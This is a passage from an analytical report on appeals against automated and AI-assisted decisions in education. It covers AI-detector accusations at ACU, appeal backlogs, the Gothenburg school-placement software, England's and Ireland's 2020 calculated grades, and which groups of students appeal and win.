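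ACU's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called the figures "substantially overstated" but would not say how many students the university had wrongly accused. She said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, which would be roughly 1,500 if the ABC's total is right. A dismissal may mean only that the evidence was too weak, so some of those students may not have been innocent.

Broadley also said that ACU immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. The ABC obtained emails and documents indicating that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone. If ACU was going to dismiss such cases, it could have screened them out before writing to the students. ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025, more than a year after learning of problems with it.

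The time limits in Australian Catholic University's current *Student Academic Misconduct Procedure* look reasonable, but they don't cover two points where a case can wait. The leader of the course unit has five working days to look at a suspicion, and an academic integrity officer has five more to decide whether there is a case. The student then has ten working days to respond, and the officer has ten more to decide. These limits add up to six weeks. The procedure sets no limit on the wait before the university assigns a case to an officer, or between the officer's first assessment and the notice to the student, so cases can queue at either point without anyone missing a deadline. ACU told one student that ten weeks was "well within the timeframe allowed" for issuing an infringement, and blamed the number of referrals and a lack of staff.

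Deadlines for starting have a similar weakness, because they don't limit how long a case takes. Australian providers, for example, must begin dealing with an overseas student's complaint or appeal within ten working days, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Better practice complaint handling for education providers*. A better limit covers the whole time from when the student files to when she receives a decision. The OIA's *Good Practice Framework* (2022) recommends 90 calendar days for a formal appeal and any internal review of it combined.

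Staff may do no work on a case for most of a long wait. *The Algorithm on Trial*, an article in the University of Melbourne's student magazine *Farrago*, describes a student whom the university accused in March 2026, four months after she submitted her essay. The hearing lasted about five minutes, and the university dropped the allegation the following week.

### How long the last appellant waits

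Suppose 600 appeals arrive just after results day, and six reviewers each decide ten a week. Together they decide 60 a week, so the last appellant waits ten weeks and the average one about five. If results come out on 13 August, the last decision arrives on 22 October, after most university courses have begun.

A reviewer who handles ten appeals a week has about three and a half hours for each, which is realistic for a misconduct case with drafts to read. Institutions can easily allow too little time. A Melbourne tutor told Farrago that markers are paid for 30 minutes per essay, while a proper check for AI writing takes about two hours. At two hours each, the 5,400 or so AI referrals in ACU's disputed figures would take nearly seven people a year of full-time work (10,800 hours), not counting meetings or writing decisions.

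For steadier periods there is a simple formula called Little's law. If λ appeals arrive each week and each takes *W* weeks on average to decide, the average number of open cases, *L*, is

*L* = λ*W*

An office that receives 30 new appeals a week and takes an average of four weeks to close each one will have about 120 open at any time. A manager who has never timed an appeal can estimate the average wait by dividing the number of open cases by the number that arrive each week. If 240 are usually open and 30 arrive each week, the average wait is eight weeks. The OIA received 4,234 complaints in 2025, about 81 a week, and took an average of 81 days (11.6 weeks) to close each one, so it must have had around 940 open at a time. This figure is approximate because the OIA closed 284 fewer complaints than it received.

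The law does not hold during a results-day surge, or when appeals permanently arrive faster than reviewers decide them. If 66 appeals arrive each week and reviewers decide 60, the backlog grows by 312 cases in a year, and a new appellant then waits about five weeks longer than one who appealed at the start.

Delay also creates more work. About 550 of the complaints the OIA closed in 2025 were ineligible because students had brought them too early. Most of those students had started their university's own procedure and felt they had waited too long for a decision. Wonkhe's *Complaints are going up and nobody knows why* suggests, as a guess, that universities short of money are cutting the caseworkers who handle complaints. Such cuts would save less than they seem to if students then complained about the delay.

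### What exam boards and Cambridge achieve

English exam boards handled nearly 493,000 reviews after the summer 2025 exams and completed 99.9% of them on time, according to Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025). The University of Cambridge's Office of Student Conduct, Complaints and Appeals handles far fewer cases and takes much longer (*Annual Report 2024-25*).

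| Service | Number | Time limit or target | Average time | Completed on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS and A-level review of marking, priority | 29,035 | 15 days | 3.5 days | 99.9% across all AS and A-level reviews |
| AS and A-level review of marking, standard | 72,460 | 20 days | 4.5 days | 99.9% across all AS and A-level reviews |
| GCSE review of marking, standard | 383,265 | 20 days | 6.3 days | 99.9% across all GCSE reviews |
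| Cambridge, review of other university decisions | 129 investigated | 21 days | 20 days | 63% |
| Cambridge, review of exam results | 55 investigated | 38 days | 50 days | 16% |
| Cambridge, student complaints | 34 investigated | 45 days | 66 days | None |

Exam boards have an easier job because they already hold the script, the reviewer has one narrow question to answer, and they know when requests will come each year. A university reviewing an automated mark is in much the same position, so 20 days is a fair limit for such appeals. A misconduct case takes longer because the student has to find their drafts and may need a meeting.

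By Little's law, Cambridge had an average of only seven or eight exam reviews under investigation at a time during the year, which does not by itself explain why they took an average of 50 days. When OSCCA analysed delays in its complaints, the most common cause was having to ask for more information to decide whether a case was eligible, followed by the volume of cases and the team's capacity. Its staff grew from 10.1 to 13.6 full-time equivalents during the year, yet the average exam review went from 44 days to 50. OSCCA attributes this to more complex cases and to a summer peak that also overloads the academics who make the decisions. Hiring more case handlers does little to speed up reviews if the cases then wait for an academic. OSCCA has since increased the number of decision-makers significantly.

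### Temporary reviewers, priority and suspended penalties

An institution facing 600 appeals could add reviewers or change the order in which it decides the appeals. This table shows a hypothetical case in which 120 of the 600 students have an urgent deadline.

| Arrangement | Last urgent appeal decided | Last other appeal decided | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six reviewers, in order of arrival | Week 10 | Week 10 | 5 weeks |
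| Six reviewers, urgent appeals first | Week 2 | Week 10 | 5 weeks |
| Twenty reviewers, in order of arrival | Week 3 | Week 3 | 1.5 weeks |

Twenty reviewers working for three weeks cost about the same in wages as six working for ten, but the larger team has 14 more people to train and test. Testing them on 40 planted cases each, at the £300 per reviewer estimated earlier, would cost £4,200, plus the cost of training. Both have to be finished before results day, so the institution must recruit the reviewers in spring, before any appeals have been filed. Retired examiners and staff from other departments are obvious candidates.

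Putting urgent cases first needs no extra staff, but the other 480 students wait six weeks on average instead of five. It also stops working if most appeals count as urgent. In England, schools requested the priority service for about 29% of AS and A-level marking reviews in summer 2025. The fairest test of urgency is a date, such as the start of a course, the expiry of a visa or an employer's deadline. Madeleine would have qualified under this test on the day she received the email. The form should ask for the date, and the student should be able to update it later, because an appeal can become urgent while the student waits.

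Suspending the penalty during an appeal makes the wait less damaging, though no shorter. Under a rule at the Australian National University (2017), the vice-chancellor may let a student whose enrolment has been terminated continue studying until the appeals committee decides. Rutgers instead imposes no sanction until appeals are over. Rutgers' automatic rule is better, since a student who has just lost her place is in a weak position to argue for an exception.

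The main objection is that guilty students will appeal just to delay the outcome. Some will, and a final-year student might graduate before the decision. The university can award the degree provisionally, or revoke it later. It may need to keep some restrictions in place where patients or other students could be at risk, for example on a nursing placement. A short time limit also makes stalling less useful.

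None of this would have helped Madeleine, because ACU had not imposed a penalty. ACU's current procedure requires staff to request a "results withheld" grade for the unit if a case is still open at the end of the study period. A slow investigation can therefore do an accused student much the same harm as a finding of guilt. ACU could instead issue a provisional result and reserve the right to change it.

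A low mark is also hard to suspend, because there is no other mark to use in the meantime. If a university place depends on the mark, the university would have to hold the place open until the appeal is decided. The OIA recommends telling students how to protect their position while they wait, such as by taking a resit. A student who skips the resit because she expects to win could lose a year if her appeal fails.

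### Records that let someone check the decision later

An appeal may reach an ombudsman a year or more after the software produced its result. By then the lecturer may have left and the vendor may have replaced the model. Nobody can reconstruct the decision unless the institution saved its details at the time.

| What to keep | What it lets a reviewer check |
|---|---|
| The student's file exactly as she submitted it, or the data the software used about her | Whether the software read the right essay, all of it, and correct data |
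| The full output, including part marks and highlighted passages | Whether staff understood the result |
| The product, version, settings and threshold | Whether a new run tests the same system |
| Who saw the output, when, and what they did next | Whether a person was meaningfully involved |

Existing record-keeping rules may not cover software versions or settings. Australian Catholic University's *Student Academic Integrity and Misconduct Policy* requires staff to record every allegation and investigation, keep a register of findings and report patterns to the faculties twice a year, but it mentions neither. When the paramedic student whom Bergin interviewed asked for more evidence than a report marking 84% of the essay as AI-written, the university sent the same essay without the highlighting.

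The institution should keep these records until the deadline for the last possible appeal has passed. In England and Wales, this is at least a year after the university's final decision, because the student can still complain to the OIA until then. The institution should then delete the records, especially webcam recordings from online exams.

### Updates and contract terms

An update can change what software does without any change to the policy that approved it. Biranchi Poudyal, a researcher at Charles Darwin University in Australia, gives a hypothetical example in Internet Policy Review's *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* (November 2026). A university approves a tool to draft feedback, and an update then lets the tool propose grades and upload them once the lecturer clicks "Confirm". Poudyal argues that the university should have to approve the tool again, and that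 the same should apply if an update changes the software's role in misconduct cases or moves the human check to a later point in the assessment.

Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a university that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of a provider. A high-risk system that has already passed a conformity assessment, the official check that it meets the Act's requirements, must be assessed again if it is substantially modified. These rules will not cover every update that matters to students, since a vendor can adjust a detector's threshold without changing its purpose.

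Poudyal also wants universities to test a modified detector on relevant student writing before using its scores. They could keep a fixed set of essays known to be students' own work and run each new version on it. If the old version flags 20 of 2,000 such essays and the new one flags 60, the false positive rate has risen from 1% to 3%. If 10% of essays are AI-written and the detector catches 80% of them, as in the earlier example, the chance that a flag is right falls from 90% to 75%. With a set of only 200 essays, flags would rise from about two to about six, which could easily be chance.

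If an updated version of the tool clears a student's essay while her appeal is still open, the reviewer should treat this as evidence in her favour, because two versions of comparable quality have given different results. The reviewer still needs the original result to know what the university relied on.

The university can do little of this without the vendor, so it should settle the vendor's duties before signing the contract. The vendor should announce changes in advance, label every output with the version of the system that produced it, and keep old versions available for as long as students can appeal. It should also answer a reviewer's technical questions within a few working days and let the university show the answers to the student and the ombudsman. These duties have to continue after the contract ends.

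Vendors will object that keeping old versions running costs money and that detailed answers help people evade detection. A small college may also lack the bargaining power to insist on either, though colleges could negotiate together. When a vendor cannot or will not help, colleges can still protect students by requiring the reviewer to disregard any score that nobody can explain or reproduce by the deadline for deciding the appeal.

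### When to switch the software off

Institutions should keep budgeting for reviewers until the last appeal is over, even after they stop paying the software's licence fee. When ACU abandoned its detector, it still needed staff who understood the old reports.

An institution can also decide in advance how large a backlog it will accept. If students should wait no more than four weeks and reviewers decide 60 appeals a week, the limit is 240 open cases. When the backlog exceeds that limit, the institution stops using the software for new decisions until the backlog falls. Without a limit set in advance, the managers who chose the software are likely to delay suspending it.

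The rule suits detectors better than automated marking. A university can stop running essays through a detector the same day, but an exam board needs people ready to take over before it can stop automated marking halfway through an exam season. Lecturers will still suspect students after a detector is dropped. In September 2025, six months after ACU dropped its detector, students were still complaining online about accusations of AI use. Reviewers may also reject appeals hastily to stay under the limit, so the institution needs to keep testing their decisions with planted cases.

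### Using AI to handle the appeals

In *AI in academic investigations*, an article for the law firm MinterEllison, McQuillen, Wells and Potter (2025) argue that AI could speed up misconduct investigations without extra staff because it can compare statements for inconsistencies and draft reports and findings almost instantly. They add that slow investigations harm students and that human investigators have biases too. These are serious points for someone in Madeleine's position, who might well have preferred a quick answer from a machine to one from a person after six months.

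But if a program rejects an appeal, the student gets a second automated decision instead of the human review she was promised. In Europe she could then demand human intervention in that decision too, if it affected her significantly. Having a person sign the program's draft is not much better, because the draft may anchor the reviewer as a machine's mark does. McQuillen and colleagues accept part of this. They want universities to explain their use of AI to students, let students challenge its output, and give them enough time to reply however fast the software works.

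AI is much safer for the administrative work that supports the decision. It can check a form for missing documents while the student fills it in, which would address the most common cause of delay in Cambridge's complaints. It can also put emails and drafts in date order, with links to the originals, and transcribe meetings. If this cut a reviewer's time per appeal from three and a half hours to two and a half, six reviewers could decide 84 appeals a week instead of 60, and the last of the 600 appellants would wait just over seven weeks instead of ten.

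Software can reasonably sort appeals by deadline, provided that someone checks the dates. It should not rank them by how strong they look, because students who write awkwardly or have no adviser would tend to end up last, and reviewers who know the ranking may prejudge the appeals.

A university could still let software identify appeals that should obviously succeed, such as when the detector's report is for another student's essay. A member of staff could confirm the mistake in minutes and clear the student the same day. Appeals the software does not identify would go to a reviewer as usual, with no note that the software had found nothing.

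## Remedies, and errors that affect many students at once

After a reviewer upholds an appeal, someone still has to carry out the decision. At a university this can involve the department, the registry, the finance office and several outside bodies, and the reviewer usually controls none of them.

### Carrying out one decision

Suppose a panel gave a student zero for an essay because of a detector's score, and a reviewer clears her four months later. Cancelling the zero does not give her a mark, because the lecturer may never have marked the essay on its merits. Someone now has to mark it, preferably someone who did not accuse her. The old decision has probably also affected much more than the essay.

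| Where the old decision went | What has to change | How the correction can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Course result | The registry recalculates the course mark, the average and any degree class | Staff replace the essay mark but not the results that depend on it |
| Transcript | The university issues a new one and sends it to whoever received the old one | An employer keeps the old copy |
| Misconduct register | Staff delete the finding | A later panel treats a new accusation as a second offence |
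| Holds and penalties | The university restores her enrolment and funding and refunds any resit fee | A hold in a separate system still blocks her registration |
| Linked databases | Every system receives the new mark | An overnight transfer copies the old mark back |

If the registry corrects its own record but the online learning platform still holds an incorrect zero and sends its marks across every night, the zero returns the next morning and nobody gets a warning. The White House wanted new decisions to reach every part of the system. Staff can check this by keeping the appeal open for a few weeks, then printing a fresh transcript and looking the student up in each linked system.

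European students have some legal help with copies held elsewhere. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that corrects inaccurate personal data must tell everyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The student can also ask who the recipients were.

Lost chances are harder to repair. If a student had a 40% chance of a job that would have paid her £8,000 more in its first year than the work she found, £3,200 would be a reasonable payment, but nobody really knows what the chance was. A prompt letter may do more good. The Australian nursing student whose transcript read "results withheld" would probably have gained more from a letter telling hospitals that the delay was the university's fault than from compensation a year later.

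### Why places are harder to restore than grades

Raising one student's grade usually takes nothing from anyone else, but a school place wrongly denied to one child has gone to another, who did nothing wrong and may have made friends there. The authority can move the second child, create an extra place, or offer the first child something else, such as priority the following year. Creating a place is the kindest solution, but classrooms and laboratories can hold only so many students. The authority could also keep a few places back until appeals are over, though this would make some other families wait.

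Speed matters more in appeals about school places than in appeals about grades. A university can correct a mark as accurately in November as in August, but by November a school may have no free places, and a child who has settled in at another school may not want to move.

### Gothenburg's school placements

In spring 2020 Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, first used software to allocate school places, for about 12,000 children due to start at a new school. Administrators had previously made the placements by hand, using spreadsheets. Charlotta Kronblad, whose son was one of the children, describes the case in a chapter of *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), an essay collection from the European think tank FEPS. She is a former lawyer who researches digital technology at the University of Gothenburg.

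Swedish law gives children the school their parents choose, unless this would deprive another child of a place near home. If a city ranks children by distance, it has to measure the walking or cycling route. Gothenburg's software measured straight lines instead, even across the wide river that divides the city.

Parents saw the school placements online on 30 April. The software had split the class of Kronblad's son among eight schools and sent four children from one block to four different schools. About a hundred children from the district of Majorna were placed in schools across the river, which they could reach only by a combination of tram, bus and boat. Kronblad recalls in *I took an algorithm to court in Sweden. The algorithm won* (The Guardian, 2026) that officials calmly told parents they could appeal, "as if it were a matter of taste".

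By 20 May about 875 families had appealed and about 2,500 had applied to change schools, according to Göteborgs Stad's press release *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (2020). The share of children who got none of their choices had risen from 4% to 13%, even though parents could now list five schools instead of three.

An invented example shows why individual appeals were a poor way to find the fault. Quay and Hill, two schools on the south bank of a river, and North, a school on the north bank, each have one place left. Anna lives on the north bank near North, but Quay is slightly closer in a straight line, so the software sends her there. Bo, who lives a short walk from Quay, is sent to Hill instead. He takes the place that would have gone to Cilla, who lives a little further from Hill, and she is sent across the river to North. If only Cilla appeals, the reviewer will find that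 Hill is full and that Bo lives nearer to it by any measure. Her placement looks correct because the mistake happened at Quay, a school she may never have asked for. Correcting it would require moving all three children.

### What the city corrected

For children about to start year 4, city staff looked for pupils who had received a distant school they had not chosen, whether or not their parents had appealed. The city offered about 70 of them a new place, and they could keep the old one if they preferred. It promised that no child would lose a place they wanted to keep.

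Staff searched for long journeys, which were only one symptom of the fault. The city's limits were roughly two, four or eight kilometres, depending on the child's age, so the search would have missed a 13-year-old sent to a school seven kilometres away, even if a lawful calculation would have given her the school across the street. A complete correction would have required rerunning the allocation with walking routes and comparing the two results for every child.

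By July the city had issued about 500 new decisions to children who lived too far away or were entitled to a new place for other reasons. It then decided about 2,100 applications to change schools. Göteborgs Stad's *Grundskoleförvaltningen är klar med ansökningar om skolbyten* (2020) reports that about 500 of these children received an offer and 1,600 did not, many because the schools they wanted were full. This was a consequence of the city's promise that every child could keep her place. I think the city was still right to make that promise, since the mistake was its own and not the children's, but it should also have funded extra places.

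Ad hoc correction also created unfairness. An outside review, summarised in Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020), found that parents, managers and politicians had put improper pressure on caseworkers. In the cases they sampled, the reviewers found no child who had gained a wrong placement through this pressure. But staff had not treated all cases alike because their instructions changed during the work, and some pupils may have benefited when particular schools expanded.

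Estimates of how many children were affected vary, partly because many different allocations would have been lawful. Stockholm School of Economics' *Tech seminar* (2022) reports that over 1,000 children were wrongly placed. In an article for FEPS (2025), Kronblad writes that about 700 spent all their lower secondary years at the wrong school.

In March 2021, the city's auditors gave the schools board the more serious of their two grades of formal criticism but recommended discharging its members from liability (Göteborgs Stad, *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad*, 2021). According to Kronblad's summary of the audit, headteachers and the software's developers had warned the authority about the straight-line distances. The software also gave too little weight to parents' choices and had wrong addresses for some schools. Staff made only a few spot checks before releasing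 the results, because managers worried that administrators would be tempted to alter individual placements. The official who formally made the decisions had not seen them.

The next year, the share of children who got none of their choices fell to 5%, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Beslut om skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola*. New rules may have helped, but there were also about 2,000 fewer children to place, and the city had reorganised many schools.

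### Kronblad's court case

Kronblad sued the city in May 2020. She wanted the Gothenburg Administrative Court to rule that the software, and therefore the whole allocation, was unlawful, so that the city would have to place every child again. She did not ask for a different school for her son. She argued that the city had used straight-line distances, neglected parents' choices and fully automated the decisions, which Swedish municipalities could not lawfully do until July 2022.

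Kronblad had asked the city for the algorithm in about 20 emails and never received it, so she worked backwards from a list of actual placements to show how it must have operated. The city replied that the software had only supported human decisions, and offered no evidence. The court held that Kronblad had to disprove the city's claim, and ruled against her without ever looking at the algorithm. A higher court refused to hear her appeal. She appealed to the Supreme Administrative Court and sent it the auditors' report, which supported her on the main points, but that court also refused to hear the case, without giving reasons.

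Swedish law did not require this result. In a later placement case, the same court, Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg (2024), explained that the burden of proof normally lies with the complainant but can shift to the municipality, which may have to account for the basis of its decision. It cited a ruling from 2010, ten years before Kronblad sued. Shifting the burden would have required little work from the city, which could have answered her by handing over the instructions it had given its supplier. It could have used the same documents for every other family.

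A ruling for Kronblad might have cancelled thousands of placements that families were happy with. That risk is a better argument for the court's caution, but it justifies limiting the remedy, for example by letting settled children stay, rather than leaving the software unexamined. Kronblad now wants authorities to bear the burden of proof when they use algorithms, and courts to be able to review whether the code is lawful.

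### England's A-level grades

England's 2020 exam grades raised a different problem, because the software apparently worked as designed. After the government cancelled exams during the pandemic, teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual's model predicted how many students at each school would get each grade, mainly from the school's results in the previous three years, adjusted for how well its current and past students had done in earlier exams. It then assigned the grades in the order teachers had ranked the students.

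Suppose the model predicted two As and six Bs for a class of 20, and the teacher had recommended five As. The students ranked third, fourth and fifth would get Bs, largely because of how earlier students at the school had done. Students in very small classes, which are more common in private schools, kept their teachers' grades because the model had too little data. About 39% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' estimates.

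The permitted appeals did not address this. A school could appeal if someone had made an administrative error or used the wrong data. Shortly before results day, Ofqual also agreed to consider evidence that a school's past results were a poor guide, for instance because a boys' school had begun to admit girls. Students could not challenge their teachers' estimates or rankings. The government then promised that students could rely on their mock exam marks. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August, two days after the results, and withdrew them within hours.

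The University of Gothenburg article *Fair algorithms no guarantee for equal education* mentions the student protests held under the slogan "F*ck the algorithm". In it, the education researcher Marie Utterberg Modén argues that people cannot judge whether an AI system is fair without looking at what happens when schools use it. The English case supports her point, because a reviewer could have checked every line of the code and found nothing to correct.

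On 17 August Ofqual replaced calculated grades with teachers' estimates wherever the estimates were higher. Its chair, Roger Taylor, said the original approach had caused anguish and damaged public confidence. He added that relying on schools to appeal had burdened teachers as they prepared for the new term. Affected students did not have to appeal to get the higher grade, but the change caused other problems. The share of A-level grades at A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third. Some universities had already filled their courses, and although the government lifted its limits on student numbers, some students had to wait a year.

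### Ireland's calculated grades

Ireland also replaced its 2020 school-leaving exams with grades that combined teachers' estimates and a statistical model. After the events in England, the government removed schools' past results from the model. The model still used students' results from exams taken about three years earlier, and the programmers made two mistakes in the code that handled them. The code should have counted each student's results in Irish, English, maths and her two best other subjects, but it used her two worst other subjects instead. It also included a civics course that it should have left out.

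The model used these earlier results for whole classes, so a student could not have found the mistake by checking her own record. An appeal would not have helped either, because it covered only whether her school and the education department had entered and transferred her data correctly. The contractor that wrote the code found the first error about two weeks after results day, and the department found the second while checking the first.

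The department announced the errors on 30 September and had an outside testing organisation review the code. In early October it raised the grades of about 6,100 students, whether or not they had appealed. Several hundred of these students also received a better college offer. Nearly 8,000 students had received at least one grade that was too high, and they kept those grades.

| | Gothenburg | England | Ireland |
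|---|---|---|---|
| Main fault | Straight-line distances | Tying students to their school's past results | Two coding errors |
| Could one student's appeal reveal it? | Rarely | No, because the design was not a ground of appeal | No, because appeals covered only data handling |
| Who received a correction | Children with long journeys, and others if places were free | Everyone graded below the teacher's estimate | Everyone graded too low |
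| Could anyone lose a place or grade? | No | No | No |
| Time from results to the main correction | Three weeks to two months | Four days | Under four weeks |

Ireland handled its error best, but its error was also the easiest to fix. Once the programmers knew what the code should have done, they could correct it, run it again and see whose grades changed. England had to change its rules as well as the grades, and Gothenburg could not give two children the same school place.

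### When one appeal should lead to a check of every case

Institutions often wait for a large number of successful appeals before they suspect a system-wide error. This is a mistake, because a fault that affects many students may lead to only a few successful appeals. If a fault affects *M* students, a share *a* of them appeal, and a share *u* of those appeals succeed, the expected number of successes is *Mau*. For example, if a fault lowers the marks of 200 students, 3% of them appeal, and half of those appeals succeed, the expected number is three, or one for about every 67 affected students (1/*au*). A university that waited for ten successes would probably never investigate the fault.

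A reviewer who upholds an appeal should first ask whether the cause could have affected anyone else. If it could, that one case is enough reason to check others. If a child's "nearest" school is across a river with no bridge nearby, the distance measure is faulty, and the authority should check every child it ranked that way. If a clerk attached the wrong essay to one report, only the other reports the clerk handled that day need checking.

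When nobody knows the cause of an error, the institution has to look for clusters of successful appeals. If a fifth of appeals normally succeed, 20 appeals about the same exam question should produce about four successes, and nine or more would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Four successes in a course with five appeals would be about as surprising. An exam board that watches 50 questions with a one-in-100 test will still get at least one false alarm in about 40% of exam seasons, so an alarm should lead to a small check first. Staff could re-mark 60 randomly chosen answers from students who did not appeal, which would cost £450 at 15 minutes per answer and £30 an hour.

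If any of the 60 randomly checked cases shows the suspected fault, the institution should check the whole group. If none does, the fault probably affects fewer than 5% of the group, which could still be nearly 100 students out of 2,000. The reviewers should then keep looking for the cause in the appeals that succeeded. The institution should also run random checks when there is no cluster of appeals, because a group that seldom appeals may never produce one.

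The overall results can point to an error before anyone appeals. Gothenburg could have noticed that the share of children who got none of their chosen schools had tripled, and delayed announcing the placements. It could then have changed every placement without withdrawing places already offered.

A rule based only on upheld appeals would not have detected England's problem, because the appeal rules excluded the main objection. Institutions should also count the appeals they reject as outside the permitted grounds. If hundreds of students make the same inadmissible complaint, someone with the power to change the rules should read it.

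### Students who did not appeal, and marks that were too high

Everyone affected by a system-wide error should get the correction without having to ask. Kronblad argues that justice should not depend on having parents with the knowledge and the will to appeal. Gothenburg's officials gave a similar reason for including year 4 children whose parents had not appealed.

Decisions have to become final at some point, because people plan around results and a university can't re-examine every mark it has ever given. This justifies a limit on how far back a general check goes, but it doesn't justify checking only the results of students who appealed. A student usually had no way to know about the fault, so her silence does not mean that she accepted the result.

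Higher marks can go straight onto the record, with a letter explaining the change, but a new school place has to be offered to the family, since a move might now do the child more harm than good. In July 2020 Gothenburg gave families four weeks to reply because of the summer holidays, but an offer lapsed if nobody answered. Staff should at least telephone the family before treating silence as a refusal.

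Lowering marks is more difficult. A student in England who asks for a review knows that her mark may fall and accepts that risk, which students included in a general check have not done. Many will also have relied on the published mark, perhaps by turning down another course. However, letting them keep a mark that is too high can harm other students. The Irish students with inflated grades competed for college places with people whose grades were right, and some of those people presumably missed out on places without ever knowing why.

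I would let marks go up or down until results are published, and only up afterwards, except in qualifications that protect the public. If software wrongly passed nursing students in a drug-calculation test, the university should act on the error, but offer the students a free retest before withdrawing any passes.

### One AI mark that nobody can explain

A general check depends on knowing which cases are similar, and AI marking can make this impossible. In her working paper for Ofqual, Williamson describes current AI models as "black boxes" whose outputs even experts find difficult to explain, and says it is an open question how much human involvement accountability needs. If an exam board finds one mark it cannot explain, it has to decide whether people should re-mark the whole exam.

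The remedy should depend partly on the type of marking software. Older marking engines score chosen features of a text. Experts can trace how such an engine produced a mark, so they can find the other answers with the same problem. They can't do this with a large language model, which may give the same answer different marks on different runs. Running the model again therefore can't show whether the first mark was a one-off.

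The best argument for a full re-mark is that when a human examiner proves unreliable, the exam board can re-mark that examiner's scripts. If one model marked the whole exam, the same approach would mean re-marking every student's script. But one strange mark does not show that a human examiner is unreliable, and a board that re-marked 10,000 scripts every time a model gave a strange mark would soon stop using the software.

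A sensible first step is to re-mark a sample. Under the costs assumed earlier for blind re-marking, 300 scripts cost about £2,700 and all 10,000 cost £90,000. If none of the 300 marks is badly wrong, the true rate is probably below 1%. If three are, the best estimate is 100 bad marks in the whole exam, with a plausible range of about 34 to 290. Re-marking every script to find those 100 would cost about £900 per bad mark. I think the board should pay for this if the exam decides university places, because it chose a marker whose mistakes it cannot trace. For a practice test, it could tell students about the problem and re-mark any script on request.

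## Who appeals, who wins, and what the numbers show

Institutions seldom re-check everyone's results, so a student whose result is wrong usually has to appeal to get it changed. If some groups appeal less often, or lose more often, an appeal procedure can help every group and still widen the gaps between them.

### The errors that appeals leave behind

Let *e* be the share of students who receive a wrong decision against them, *a* the share of those students who appeal, and *c* the share of their appeals that succeed. Appeals then put right a share *e* × *a* × *c* of all decisions, and the share of students who still have a wrong decision is

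*e* × (1 − *a* × *c*)

This table applies the formula to two invented groups of 10,000 students each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions (*e*) | 400 (4%) | 600 (6%) |
| Wronged students who appeal (*a*) | 200 (50%) | 90 (15%) |
| Appeals that succeed (*c*) | 160 (80%) | 63 (70%) |
| Students still wronged | 240 (2.4%) | 537 (5.4%) |

Before any appeals, students in group B were 1.5 times as likely as those in group A to have a wrong result. Afterwards, they were about 2.2 times as likely, even though appeals had helped 63 students in group B.

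Better reviewers would do little for group B, because most of its wronged students never reach a reviewer. If *c* rose from 70% to 80%, the share still wronged would fall only from 5.4% to 5.3%. If half the wronged students appealed, it would fall to 3.9%. Making the software as accurate for group B as for group A would reduce it to 3.6%.

An institution cannot calculate *a* or *c* from its records, because it knows how many students appealed but not how many of the other students had good reason to.

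### Who asks for a review

The clearest evidence on gender comes from *Ask and You Shall Receive* (Li and Zafar, 2023), which found that male students at a large American public university were 18.6% more likely than female students to have an instructor change a grade in their favour. Surveys in the study suggest that many students of both sexes ask for regrades, but that men who ask do so more often. In an experiment with real incentives, men were also willing to pay more for the chance to ask. Differences in beliefs and personality explained almost a third of the gap.

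The best comparison between types of school in England is an old Ofqual analysis, which Scott reports in *Independent schools challenge twice as many exam results as state schools*. Independent schools requested reviews of one in eight A-level exams, compared with one in 13 for state schools and colleges. Their requests were no more likely to succeed, but if success rates were equal, their students got 1.6 times as many corrections per exam because their schools requested 1.6 times as many reviews. Burke, using similar Ofqual data in FE Week, found that colleges challenged fewer grades than schools did and that their challenges failed more often.

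Nobody outside the exam boards can easily tell whether these gaps persist. *Revealed* (2025), by the education magazine Tes, reports that the regulator, Ofqual, told Tes it had no data on review requests by school type. In a survey of more than 5,500 secondary teachers commissioned by Tes, 38% in the most deprived quarter of areas said that their school paid for reviews, compared with 6% at fee-paying schools, where parents usually pay. When a school pays, a tight budget gives it a reason to request fewer reviews.

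In Scotland, local authority schools used to have a lower appeal rate than independent schools but now have a higher one. In 2015, when schools had to pay £29.75 for a marking review that changed nothing, local authority schools appealed 2.1% of results and independent schools appealed 6%, according to Education Business' *State educated pupils less likely to appeal exam results*. By 2025, when appeals were free and students could file their own, the rates were 9.1% for local authority schools and 7.6% for independent schools. The grounds for appeal also changed in those ten years, so removing the fee may not explain the whole reversal.

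SQA's *Summary of Appeal Outcomes 2025* is unusually informative because it covers both who appealed and who won. The last column here combines the two.

| Scotland, 2025 | Grades appealed | Appeals that raised the grade | Grades raised per 1,000 awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived fifth of areas | 9.4% | 4.2% | 3.9 |
| Least deprived fifth of areas | 8.3% | 7.0% | 5.8 |
| Local authority schools | 9.1% | 5.9% | 5.4 |
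| Independent schools | 7.6% | 7.1% | 5.4 |
| Female students | 9.1% | 6.6% | 6.1 |
| Male students | 8.9% | 5.3% | 4.7 |

Scottish girls appealed about as often as boys and won more often, so the American pattern does not hold for every appeals procedure. Students in Scotland fill in a form or ask their school to do it, which may be less daunting than asking a lecturer in person to reconsider a grade.

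Students in the poorest areas appealed slightly more than those in the richest, yet their grades were a third less likely to rise. This does not show that reviewers treated them unfairly. At Higher, the main qualification for university entry, 8.5% of appeals against a B succeeded, compared with 3.6% of appeals against a fail. If poorer students were appealing against lower grades, part of the gap would appear even if reviewers treated everyone the same. Poorer students may also have had less advice about which grades were worth appealing, or fewer errors in their original marks.

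The evidence reviewers consider may also affect the gap in success rates between deprivation groups. In 2022, when SQA considered coursework and practice exams, success rates ranged only from 29.3% to 30.5% across the five groups, according to Tes' *Students in most affluent areas likelier to appeal exam grades*. The gap appeared after SQA stopped considering that evidence, though other things had also changed by then.

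SQA's summary has no breakdown by disability or first language. These are the comparisons an institution most needs for AI detectors and proctoring software, because a group that the software wrongly flags more often starts with a higher *e*.

### Exam reviews in England and Wales

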